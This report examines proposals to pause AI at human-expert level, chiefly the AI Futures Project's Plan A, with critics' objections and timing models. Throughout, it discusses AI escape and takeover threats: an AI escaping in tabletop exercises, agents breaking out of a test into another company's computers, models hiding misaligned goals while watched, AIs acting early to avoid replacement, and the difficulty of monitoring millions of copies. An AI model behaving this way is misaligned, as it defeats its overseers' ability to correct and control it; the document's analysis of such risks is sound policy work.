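# Pausing AI at Human-Expert Level: Reasons, Costs and Conditions for Resuming

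## What a pause at expert level is and where the idea came from

A pause at expert level is a proposal that companies improve their artificial intelligence (AI) systems until these roughly match the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, then stop making more capable ones, possibly for years, while people learn to oversee and govern anything stronger. The most detailed version is Plan A, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a year-by-year scenario that runs to 2040. Kokotajlo, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group.

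The pause stops the training of more capable models. Training is the long computation that turns data into a finished AI model, and it gives the model most of its abilities. Nearly everything else continues. Companies may keep running the models they have, sell access to them and make more copies as new chips arrive. Scientists may study the models' inner workings, and hospitals that have never used AI may start using it. Under Plan A, factories also keep making chips and robots, and in that scenario the world economy doubles roughly every year.

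The pause has no fixed term. In the scenario it lasts from around 2035 to around 2040, but governments could prolong it indefinitely if researchers had still not learned to make stronger AI safe, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview with Kokotajlo. He admits there that "pause" is a confusing word, since AI would remake society during it. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented the plan as a call to slow the race to superintelligence, while Semafor's *View* (2026) presented it as a temporary halt to frontier research, meaning work on the most advanced models. Both descriptions fit, because the plan is a long slowdown that includes two halts.

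### Expert level and what lies beyond it

In this report, expert-level AI means AI that matches or beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks without being far better than them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call it "top-expert-dominating AI". Because the standard covers nearly all tasks, a system that outdoes every mathematician but cannot manage a two-year project does not meet it. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A pause needs a capability limit somewhere between the two. While the pause lasts, nobody may train or run new AI above that limit.

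The limit restricts how capable each AI is, but not how many there are or how fast they think. Kokotajlo talked to 80,000 Hours about a billion AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed. If all of them worked for a year, they would put in a hundred billion person-years of thought, though none of them would be much cleverer than the best human specialist. So a world paused at expert level could still contain far more intellectual labour than humanity has ever had.

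Developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run AI. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which is the main reason he thinks governments could enforce a limit.

Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its developers or society intend. It is difficult because developers do not write a model's goals in code; the goals, if that is the right word, emerge from training. According to *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, a company can write down the principles it wants a model to follow and train the model on them, but it cannot check whether the training worked. It can only watch how the model behaves in the cases that have come up so far. Kokotajlo worries that a clever enough model with the wrong goals would realise this and behave well while people were watching, until it no longer had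 to.

Expert-level AI can also automate AI research, almost by definition, because improving AI is itself cognitive work. A company that reaches this level can set a very large number of copies to work on the next model, which then does better research and shortens the wait for the one after it. The very fast progress that would follow as this cycle repeats is called an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, though some researchers expect it much later. He takes seriously the possible obstacle that today's systems need many more examples than a person does to learn a new task. He thinks this matters less for AI research than for most work, because AI companies can generate the examples themselves, by recording their own staff or by letting AI agents run experiments and seeing which succeed.

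If he is right about the loop, AI would not stay at expert level by itself. In the scenario's default trajectory, where nobody intervenes, AI goes from expert level to superintelligence in two months. Anyone who wants to keep AI at expert level for years has to arrange the pause beforehand.

### Neighbouring proposals

People who disagree about AI policy often use the same words for different things. The AI Futures Project uses letters to label the main options it thinks an American president might face in 2028 or 2029, and the labels help tell the options apart.

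Some people would stop AI development now rather than wait for expert-level AI. The AI Futures Project calls its version of this Plan S, for "shut it all down". Under Plan S, countries would forbid the creation of new AIs but let people keep using existing ones. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that today's models alone could still change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. His group takes Plan S seriously. In the online discussion of the scenario's launch, it told one critic that the plan "might even be better than Plan A".

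Other proposals would slow AI development without setting a level of ability at which training stops. Under Plan C, "burn the lead", the United States regulates its own companies, but only as far as its lead over China allows. Kokotajlo estimates that lead at a few months. Plan B adds a campaign against Chinese AI, possibly including sabotage, to make the lead last longer. In the same discussion, a contributor from the organisation Lightcone preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily while letting algorithms keep improving, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances.

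A permanent ban on superintelligence could look just like a pause at expert level for the first ten years, with the same limit and the same inspectors enforcing it, but only the parties to a pause are working towards lifting the limit. In practice, the two can overlap. Plan A allows a pause that never ends if alignment is never solved. Plan S is not necessarily a permanent ban, since the AI Futures Project has discussed how a world that took that route might be better prepared to build superintelligence a few decades later.

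The remaining option is to keep racing. In Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing", companies automate their own research as fast as they can and increasingly hand weapons design and factories to AI as well. American leaders accept this because they expect China to do the same. In the scenario's short sketches of Plans B, C and D, the two governments try to negotiate, but the talks fail each time because the United States will not let China check American compliance.

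### From the 2023 letter to Plan A

The idea of an AI pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Because GPT-4 was also the best model at the time, the pause would have started immediately, but the laboratories did not carry it out.

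Later that year Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguished three types of pause among the proposals then in circulation. In a simple pause, developers stop for a while, as the letter's signatories had asked. In a surgical pause, they stop when it will do the most good, which is late enough that the existing AIs resemble the dangerous ones and safety research on them carries over, but before they are dangerous themselves. In a regulatory pause, developers stop until a government has a system for testing whether new models are safe, then resume under that system.

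Pausing at expert level is a surgical pause timed for when AI reaches the level of human experts. Its ending is closer to that of a regulatory pause, since developers resume when they can make a good enough case for safety rather than on a set date. This addresses an obvious complaint about the 2023 letter, that six months is an arbitrary length of time and GPT-4 was an arbitrary place to stop. It also raises the harder questions of how anyone would recognise the right moment and who would judge the safety case.

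Next, in 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast of how the race between AI companies would lead to superintelligence. AI Futures Project summarises the predicted outcome as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Millions of people read it, including US vice president J. D. Vance. But because it was a forecast, even readers who fully accepted it would not have known what to do.

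Meanwhile, the group ran tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, companies and the AIs themselves. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there have been about a hundred. Most begin a few months before AI research becomes fully automated, and most end with superintelligent AIs that could easily take over if their goals were bad. Three or four ended differently, in what he thinks is a pattern. An AI escaped, and the frightened great powers shut down most of the world's data centres and agreed to rebuild slowly and openly. The players in these exercises arrived at something close to Plan A on their own, but only after the escape. The new scenario drew partly on the exercises and partly on conversations with policymakers and experts at AI companies.

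Plan A appeared on 9 July 2026. The announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". Alexander, who helped to write some of it but is not a listed co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan is meant, among other purposes, to set a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else for AI, voters can ask where that leads and whether the outcome is at least as good.

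### The timeline of Plan A

The plan centres on an agreement between the United States and China, which other countries later join. The two governments forbid intelligence explosions, make companies publish their research on training, and let firms in many countries catch up with the leaders. They also ensure that, if the agreement collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since the agreement began. Inspectors and monitoring equipment in the data centres let each side see what the other is doing.

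- 2027–2028: AI develops much as it has been doing. Companies grow richer, the labour market begins to feel the effects, and AI becomes the leading issue in the 2028 presidential election.
- 2029: The United States and China reach their deal. Companies halt the training of new models for about six months while the two governments set up the means of checking on each other.
- Early 2030s: Training resumes under a moving ceiling. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate, and the resulting models are available to everyone. Developers could have reached expert level in about 2030, but they inch towards it over several years.
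- Around 2035: AI reaches expert level, and nobody may train anything stronger. The existing models multiply, and a great many of them work on alignment.
- Around 2040: People become confident enough in the result for a hand-over, the decision to trust AI with judgements that humans can no longer check. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

The AI Futures Project estimates that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, so the deal delays it by about ten years.

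It is uncertain how much of that decade is a pause in the strict sense. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo placed the start of the long halt in the mid-2030s at one point and in the late 2030s at another. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, has it begin in the mid-2030s and writes of using expert-level AI for the next ten years or so, although his own date for superintelligence leaves about five years. Semafor reported a pause of a couple of years. These figures are too rough to rely on, and in one respect they hardly matter, since the halt is meant to end when the safety work is good enough.

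Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario's first step had been for the United States to regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He argues that an American government that had already made real sacrifices at home would be more convincing in negotiations, and would have some protection in place if a breakthrough came before they ended. China would catch up slightly in the meantime, but he thinks the United States can tolerate that.

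### A recommendation, and its odds

The "A" marks the plan as a recommendation, but most of the individual events are predictions of what would follow if governments adopted the main recommendations. The payments that citizens receive once AI has taken their jobs are part recommendation and part prediction. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend a dividend with some share for people abroad. They wrote that Americans get more than foreigners because they thought a real government would do it that way, though they would prefer equal shares in the long run. Alexander describes another convention of the story, which is that the writers had America make only good choices but had every other country act as it plausibly would, including trying to cheat when it would benefit.

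The plan's success in the scenario is not evidence that it would succeed in reality, and the scenario's creators do not treat it as such. 80,000 Hours reports that they put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%, and that Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. As a rough illustration, if the 15% applies across the whole 5–20% range, the chance that the world both adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe under it is between about 4% and 17%. Most of the remaining probability covers worlds that never try such a plan, some of which may turn out well for other reasons.

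These are judgements by people who have thought about the matter for a long time, and no method exists for calculating them. Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan when he discussed it on a podcast listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. The exercises offer a little support for the claim that the plan helps. In about ten of them, the players began with an informal understanding between the United States and China to try something like Plan A, and on average those games went much better than the rest. But ten games is a small sample, his own group ran them, and the hardest political step had already been taken when play began. Even so, some of the ten ended in disaster. In one, the governments capped compute without monitoring how companies used it. Alignment research barely advanced for several years, a new administration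 removed the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over.

When asked which part of the plan is least likely to happen, Kokotajlo chose full openness about research, after also listing a major deal with China and any serious restraint on the speed of the companies. He does not expect the world to solve the problem in time. He still recommends the plan because he thinks that under present conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn against the people who built them, and a 15% risk is much lower. He is less firm in preferring Plan A to its nearest rival. He says he would have a strong reason to favour something much closer to Plan S if he became convinced that governments could keep an agreement stable for decades.

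## Why stop at expert level

People who fear superintelligence could halt AI at any level below it, and people who want the benefits of AI have a reason to let it go as far as possible. Supporters of a pause at expert level think it can satisfy both. Kokotajlo described that level to 80,000 Hours as a "sweet spot", where AI is weak enough for people to control with fairly ordinary methods but strong enough to double the economy every year. The argument has four premises:

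1. People can check and contain AI of about their own ability, but not AI far above it.
2. Without a pause, the step from expert level to superintelligence would be short.
3. Some failures stay hidden until they are irreversible, so trial and error does not suffice.
4. Expert-level AI supplies much of the labour and benefit that people want from AI.

The conclusion is that expert level is the highest level at which people can still correct their mistakes. The claims about control and hidden failures are reasons to stop there, and the claim about benefits is a reason not to stop sooner. The claim about speed explains why governments would have to arrange the pause in advance instead of waiting for signs of danger.

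### Checking an AI of one's own ability

Kokotajlo supports the first premise by arguing that control ultimately depends on human judgement. When an AI does the kind of work that people do, a human expert can review what it did and judge whether it was right, but no one can do this for work that no human understands. Under Plan A, companies would also keep the AIs in secured data centres and monitor what they do.

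Alexander adds on Astral Codex Ten that AIs at the level of top humans would still be fairly close to current ones, so the alignment techniques that mostly work today might mostly work on them too. He expects alignment to get gradually worse as AIs become more capable, because they will act more independently, scheme more coherently and find more options that their training never covered. Since the techniques might fail, Plan A's safety at this stage depends on the AIs being unable to escape even if they want to. Alexander accepts that such containment would not hold a superintelligence.

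Kokotajlo says nobody can really control today's AIs, and in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. He blames haste for much of this, and thinks a few years of heavy investment without a race would produce much better control. He may be right, but the premise then depends on what careful people could do in conditions that have never existed.

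"About their own ability" is also vague, because AI skills are uneven. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander expects the first AIs that match top human researchers to do so only on average, being much better at some things and much worse at others. By the time an AI matches experts at nearly everything, including its weak subjects, it may be far beyond any human in its strong ones. This matters most if the strong subjects include hacking or persuasion. Alexander thinks AI could most easily escape human control by becoming superhumanly persuasive, which might happen before it is fully superintelligent or widely used. Human checks could therefore fail before AI reaches expert level.

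Human judgement also fails in fields where nobody knows what a good answer looks like, including the research needed to make superintelligence safe.

### A million fast copies

During a pause at human-expert level, people would have to deal with a million fast copies of an expert at once, rather than a single expert.

This would make human checking much harder. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a million copies work at a hundred times human speed, and that reviewing work takes a person a tenth as long as doing it. In a year the copies would do 100 million person-years of work, and checking it all would occupy ten million people full-time. Checking one piece in a thousand would take only ten thousand people, but no human would look at the other 99.9%. Even a single copy would get through 1,200 hours of thought, or thirty forty-hour weeks, while its reviewer was away for twelve hours overnight.

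The number of AIs would also keep growing during a pause. Kokotajlo expects it to double once or twice a year, as fast as factories can make chips and robots. Over a five-year pause, one doubling a year would multiply the number of AIs by 32, and two would multiply it by about a thousand. In the scenario, governments worry that such growth is destabilising and limit it to roughly one doubling a year.

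Large groups can do things that none of their members could do alone, such as build a modern chip factory. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs, so AIs are doing most of the work the country depends on. Alexander defines a "point of no return" as the point after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. This includes the case where AI controls so much of the government and economy that people can no longer coordinate to change course. He thinks this probably requires AI that is both widespread and better than humans, but after several years of a pause, AI would already be widespread.

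Kokotajlo argues that most of the risk comes from AIs inventing new designs on which existing safety techniques no longer work. He thinks building more data centres and running more AIs of a familiar design would add only a little risk. This is a good argument if the danger is an unknown fault in the model, because people would have years to study one design, and a fault they found in one copy would usually be present in the rest. It is much weaker if the danger is that the copies act together. If a model has the wrong goals, its copies probably share them, and more copies could do more to achieve them.

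The case for a pause also has an internal tension. Alexander hopes that AIs no smarter than the best human researchers could solve alignment, because millions of them could work for what would feel to them like centuries. But if numbers and speed can achieve that, they could also help the AIs escape containment. The first premise is fairly plausible for one expert-level AI. It holds for a billion fast ones only if governments also limit their number, their speed or what people let them run.

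### How long the next step would take

Estimates of the gap between expert level and superintelligence vary enormously, partly because people measure it between different points. In Plan A's default trajectory it is about two months. Alexander's own figures in *My AI Opinions* are much longer. He starts counting when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives separate estimates for three later milestones:

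| Milestone | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century's technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

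The first row is the closest, though inexact, match to the gap that matters here. Most knowledge workers are not top experts, so Alexander's four years start before AI reaches expert level, and some of that time would pass before the pause began. But he also lets different AIs win in different fields, which is an easier standard than one AI being far better than everyone at nearly everything. Even allowing for these differences, his median is much longer than two months.

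He expects a fairly short gap mainly because AI has gone from worse than a child to expert in a few years in many fields, and the distance from expert to better than any human is smaller. In chess and Go, AI covered that distance in only a few years. His reasons why the gap might be longer include shortages of compute and the limits of training data, which may help an AI reach the human range more than exceed it. He calls the effect of AI improving itself one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, since it could stall for lack of compute or make progress extremely fast.

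Whether progress speeds up once AI does the research depends on how much each generation of AI accelerates research and how much harder each further improvement is to find. To use invented numbers, suppose the first generation takes twelve months, each generation makes research four times faster, and each improvement takes twice as much research as the last. The generations then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and however many follow, they all arrive within two years. If research instead becomes only twice as fast each time and improvements become three times as hard, the generations take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

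The technologist Ramez Naam expects something like the slower case. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes him as saying that AI has "steep power law diminishing returns", meaning that each equal step forward takes a multiple of the effort of the last. Naam thinks this makes an explosion driven by software alone improbable. thezvi replies that such an explosion is possible in plenty of good models, and that the explosions in *AI 2027* and Plan A do not come from software alone. The second point is stronger. New chips let AI researchers run more experiments, which raises the first of the two rates. But chips take time to make, so an explosion that needed them would probably be slower.

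Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. This is evidence against the view that an intelligence explosion has begun. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with expert-level AI, because people would no longer be the slowest part of the loop.

People outside Kokotajlo's circle also believe in a fast step. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that 53% of the machine learning researchers who responded to a 2023 AI Impacts survey thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The survey defined this as a feedback loop, caused by AI automating most research and development, that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. This definition concerns technology in general, so the result doesn't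 directly estimate the gap.

### If the gap is long

A long gap between expert-level and superhuman AI would make a pause less urgent. Governments could observe expert-level AI for a year or two before deciding whether to pause. A covert project would gain less from each month of cheating. If AI got stuck near human level for a decade, the capability limit would forbid only systems that nobody knew how to build, so the pause would have little effect, good or bad.

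But even a gap of several years might be too short for the safety work. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this work will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans were doing it. Alexander's distribution gives a rough test if we treat his gap as starting at expert level. Ordinary progress would then allow enough time in about three cases out of four if the work takes one year, but in only one out of four if it takes ten.

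So the argument can still hold if the second premise is wrong about the two months, provided that the gap is shorter than the time the work takes. But nobody is likely to know how long the gap is until the loop is already running. If it turned out to be two months, it would be too late by then to start negotiating with China.

### Failures that nobody sees in time

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by letting it fail in small ways and fixing what went wrong. But if a clever AI can hide its goals, as Kokotajlo fears, developers have no quick way to tell whether they have made the most serious kind of mistake. They would also have many chances to make it, because reaching superintelligence may involve several changes of basic design, with many training runs under each. Kokotajlo expects that developers will sometimes have to stop and redo a stage.

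Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that an intelligence explosion would force society to deal with a series of major challenges much faster than human institutions can work. Even if failures were easy to see, there would be no time for slow trial and error.

Alexander is less sure that the dangerous failures would stay hidden. He gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return. A warning shot is an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as 9/11 or the start of the Covid pandemic did. Today's AIs fail in strange and uncoordinated ways, so one may do something terrible before any is clever enough to wait. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might also act now, even if it is unlikely to succeed. (A pause could weaken that motive, since fewer new models would arrive to replace it.) But he notes that people may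 be slow to give AI control of anything important, and that companies can dismiss small accidents as ordinary bugs.

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, whom thezvi quotes, goes further and defends trial and error. He asks what anyone could have learned about making Mythos, a powerful 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, safe if AI had stopped in 2023. He thinks alignment has improved along with capability and will keep improving because customers want AI that behaves. Larsen, one of Plan A's creators, answered that the plan would have developers advance AI quickly to the level of top experts and pause only then.

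Larsen's answer addresses the question about 2023, since at expert level researchers would have the relevant kind of AI to study, but it doesn't address Tabarrok's claim about the market. The problem with that claim is that customers reward good behaviour they can see, and the progress he cites came from fixing faults that had already become apparent.

The third premise has its own gap, because an expert-level AI can hide its goals too. It could do honest work for the whole pause and wait for people to raise the limit. Stopping at expert level gives people time to look for such an AI but doesn't guarantee that they will find it. If they found it at that level, they could still shut it down and train another, but this again depends on whether they would really be in control.

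### What expert-level AI could already supply

Kokotajlo argues that, for economic purposes, an expert-level AI is a worker that costs less and works faster than a human. At first such workers are few and can do only desk jobs, so their effect is small. Then factories build more chips, and robots begin to do physical work. Once the artificial workforce is larger than the human one, the whole economy grows at roughly the same rate as the artificial workforce. None of this requires an AI smarter than a top human. Alexander uses this argument on Astral Codex Ten to argue that the "slow" world of Plan A would move faster than the fast one that opponents of a slowdown imagine.

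Many readers doubt the scenario's speed. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of the plan, thinks the scenario has AI spreading through the economy too fast, and thezvi also finds its forecasts optimistic. Alexander himself gives only a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than ten years.

If the doubters are right, the benefits of expert-level AI will arrive later than in the scenario, but a pause would also give up less. While hospitals and firms are still learning to use AI as good as their best staff, even better AI would add relatively little. Alexander's median estimate for the time from expert-level to superhuman AI is shorter than his median for how long expert-level AI will take to spread, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI would arrive before people had finished adopting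 the expert-level kind.

Premise 4 alone does not establish expert level as the place to stop. Less capable AI is also useful, and the more useful it is, the stronger the case for stopping earlier.

### The objection that superintelligence is not near

The critics who reject the argument most thoroughly deny that superintelligence is close, or that it would be powerful enough for the argument to apply. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found the scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to start. In a reaction that thezvi reproduces, he describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like himself, who do not. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, claims that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI.

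Some people who take superintelligence seriously still expect a longer wait than Kokotajlo does. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. Expert level is a higher standard, so his figures imply at least a 25% chance that AI will not have reached it by 2045.

Kokotajlo's reply on timing relies on trends. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a human would take to do the coding tasks that AI can complete on its own. That time grew exponentially for years, until the best models became too good for METR's tests. Kokotajlo also estimates that AI able to automate the whole economy would earn about $40 trillion a year, and that a company would build such AI well before its revenue reached that level. OpenAI's revenue has been roughly tripling every year, and at that rate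 it would enter the relevant range by the early 2030s. He adds that sceptics have repeatedly said AI would never do certain things, and that it has usually done them within a couple of years.

The evidence from coding is better than the evidence from revenue, because revenue measures what customers will pay for and could keep growing for years without AI matching experts at everything. Both trends concern AI reaching expert level, and they provide little evidence about how much further it could go, which is what Lee disputes.

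The case for a pause requires only an AI that people could no longer correct, not an omnipotent one, and AI might get there through persuasion or by running most of the economy. But Alexander grants Lee's side that new technology normally takes a lot of tinkering by many people, which intelligence may not be able to skip. His own figures imply a 25% chance that the point of no return comes more than fifty years after AI can do most knowledge work.

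Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this disagreement explains most of the quarrel over Plan A. He would side with the plan's opponents if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, but would be closer to its supporters if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. In that case he would consider the plan naive and every alternative "naive squared". He has no idea which view is right. He suggests that both camps agree now on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. thezvi likes this in theory but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because developers have already passed many supposed red lines with little hesitation.

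A pause at expert level already has a trigger of this kind. If AI never reaches that level, the long halt never begins, and a sceptic who turns out to be right loses nothing from it. But Plan A's 2029 halt, moving ceiling and data centre inspections all come years before expert level, and they would burden people even if superintelligence never arrived. thezvi, who believes that superintelligence is coming soon, accepts that carrying out the plan would be a very large mistake if it were not coming before 2050.

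## Stopping now or waiting for expert level

Some people who want a pause want it as soon as possible, because by the time a pause at expert level begins, developers will have spent years making AI more dangerous. Others would wait until expert level, but both groups agree that developers must stop at some point. The disagreement goes back at least to 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that some of the early reasons for waiting no longer apply.

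"Pause now" can mean many things. In 2026 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, published a short case for pausing as soon as possible. One reader complained that she had not specified a policy. Another listed some candidates, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size or a freeze on data centres, and warned that a real law might exempt the intelligence agencies. A defender answered that Grace was only asking whether people who favour a later pause have a good reason not to start the same pause now. That is a fair question, but the answer depends on the policy, because several reasons for waiting apply to a company or country that stops alone and not to an international pause.

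### What better AI would add

Safety researchers need AI to study and to help with their work, and better AI may be more useful for both. In a 2023 online debate about pausing, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that alignment depends on feedback, in which researchers notice a fault, correct it and test again. A pause would have limited researchers to studying GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought they could already align fairly well. She compared this with the years before 2020, when researchers had no general AI to experiment on and produced theories that, in her view, mostly did not apply to modern systems.

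Belrose's premise about GPT-4 is out of date. A pause today would leave researchers with AI that has solved open mathematical problems and has broken out of a test into another company's computers, so they would have plenty of faults to correct. Her point about feedback still holds, since a pause at any level stops researchers from testing their methods on the level above. But that is also an argument against pausing at expert level, and Belrose opposed pauses in general. She feared the overhang and thought enforcing a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny.

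Another contributor proposed a conditional pause, which would begin when a model reached a set score on tests of dangerous abilities and end when its developer could show that the danger would not arise. The writer expected this to win more support than an immediate pause, because most people agree that nobody should build very dangerous AI and because companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing. One suggested trigger was an AI agent completing ten or more tasks from a set by ARC Evals, now called METR. The best models would very probably meet that condition today, since even much harder METR tests have become too easy to measure them. People who accepted the argument and this trigger in 2023 therefore now have a reason to support an immediate pause.

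The argument about labour has become more important since then. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says every major AI company now plans to have AI work out how to make AI safe. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up research, guesses that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI can help substantially with the problems the pause is meant to solve. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now, though he calls this view very tentative.

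The blogger Michael Dickens, in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026), replies that AI clever enough to speed up safety work will also speed up capability research, and probably by more, because improvements in capability are easy to measure and AI tends to be best at tasks with measurable results. Recent models have improved more at mathematics and coding than at writing or philosophy. One of Davidson's critics fears that AI could set back philosophy and long-term strategy by producing convincing bad arguments faster than it makes real progress. Davidson answers that AI has been fairly good at these subjects so far.

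Dickens may well be right about the imbalance, but its effect depends on timing. Before a pause, it brings dangerous AI closer. During a pause that everyone observes, nobody uses AI to raise capability, so researchers get AI's help with safety and the imbalance would benefit only covert projects.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a model to weigh the gain from better AI against the danger of waiting for it. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and expert-level AI. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The developer stops once, for 12 months, and moves its capability-research compute into safety. What it learns during the pause helps protect every later model, although some of that knowledge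 may stop applying as models change.

| How productive safety research becomes by expert level | Share of early knowledge that still applies at expert level | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
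| No change | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, the best time to stop is about halfway through the period, and waiting until then lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than stopping now.

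The model usefully challenges the idea that a later pause is obviously better, but it does not settle whether to wait for expert level. All its inputs are assumptions. More importantly, it counts no danger after AI reaches expert level, so knowledge gained shortly before then can reduce almost none of the risk it counts. If productivity stays constant, a pause of this kind raises the risk when it begins after month 16.7. Anyone who mainly fears the next step, to superintelligence, would have to add that danger to the model, which could make the best date for a pause later.

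### Whether pausing time runs out

People who would wait often assume that developers can pause for only a limited time, so a developer that can stop for only a few months should choose the months that matter most. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that once AI can automate its own improvement, having two years for the safety work instead of two months could make an enormous difference. He worries that a voluntary pause today would use up the chance of a later one.

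A company or country that stops alone can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, supposes that the leading country is six months ahead. If it halts, its rival needs 12 months to catch up, because the rival initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances and has less to copy as the gap closes. A rival with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. So if a country stopped alone now while its rival kept building data centres, any later pause might have to be much shorter. The numbers are illustrative, but this is a good reason for a single country not to use up its lead early.

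This argument is a poor reason to delay an international pause. A reader of Grace's post made this point and added that he knew of nobody who thought such a pause was feasible but could last only a few months. Shulman has since explained that his remarks concerned the 2023 letter, which was nominally global but would have restrained only the leading American laboratory at the time. He supports agreements between governments. Critics have also told him that a rival might slow down if the leader stopped, because it felt less hurried or had nothing left to copy. He accepts that this could happen but still expects the gap to narrow.

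An international pause may have a time limit. In Gan's second model, compute keeps growing during the pause, so a covert project could catch up with the halted models in less and less time, and the parties have to pay for more monitoring to deter one. In his main example, the agreement remains worth its cost to both countries for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. This gives some support to starting early, because if a first pause taught inspectors to do the same work at half the price, a later pause could last about a year longer.

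### Whether a first pause helps the second

Pausing too early might also make people less willing to pause when it would help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong, since people might conclude that the early pause was pointless. Davidson thinks almost nothing useful would have come from pausing shortly after GPT-4.

Grace expects the opposite. She argues that many people withhold support for a pause because they think it is impossible, and that a first pause would show them it isn't. It would also leave in place the means to carry out another, and people who dislike AI but feel powerless would see that their institutions can control it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that influence grows with successful use. He cited research finding that American presidents tend to gain influence when they get their plans through Congress.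 Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is a mistake to save up political capital for the perfect moment.

Readers of Grace's post debated her claim using Covid as an example. One doubted that the world is better prepared for a pandemic now than in 2020, because lockdowns created an organised opposition that has had years to grow. Others replied that halting AI research would disrupt most people's lives far less than a lockdown, and that the rapid development of vaccines left something to build on. Another reader thought it was about 50–50 whether an early pause would make a later one more likely.

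Hubinger's evidence concerns presidents who won. Even a successful pause might not look like a win, because nobody can see the disaster it prevented. An early pause would therefore help a later one more if it also produced something visible. The six-month halt that opens Plan A would do this, since the two governments would use it to set up their inspections.

### How long it takes to stop

A common reason for waiting is that present models are not dangerous enough to justify a pause. Some people who want to stop now largely agree with that assessment of the models. One reader who argued for an early pause was 99% confident that the models being discussed at the time could not end civilisation. He wanted to stop well before models became that dangerous so that, if someone broke the pause, others would have time to intervene before the violation became catastrophic.

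Grace thinks people will also recognise the danger late. She argues that they cannot tell how dangerous the newest models are, and that by the time they are sure, it will be a very bad time to start work on a pause. Governments would also need time to arrange a pause, and AI would keep improving in the meantime. During the 2023 debate, David Manheim, a policy researcher, pointed out that nuclear arms talks between two countries take years to begin and another three or four to produce a treaty, and that climate treaties can take more than a decade. A reader of Grace's post thought a pause would probably need two rounds of negotiation and would then start two years after the agreement.

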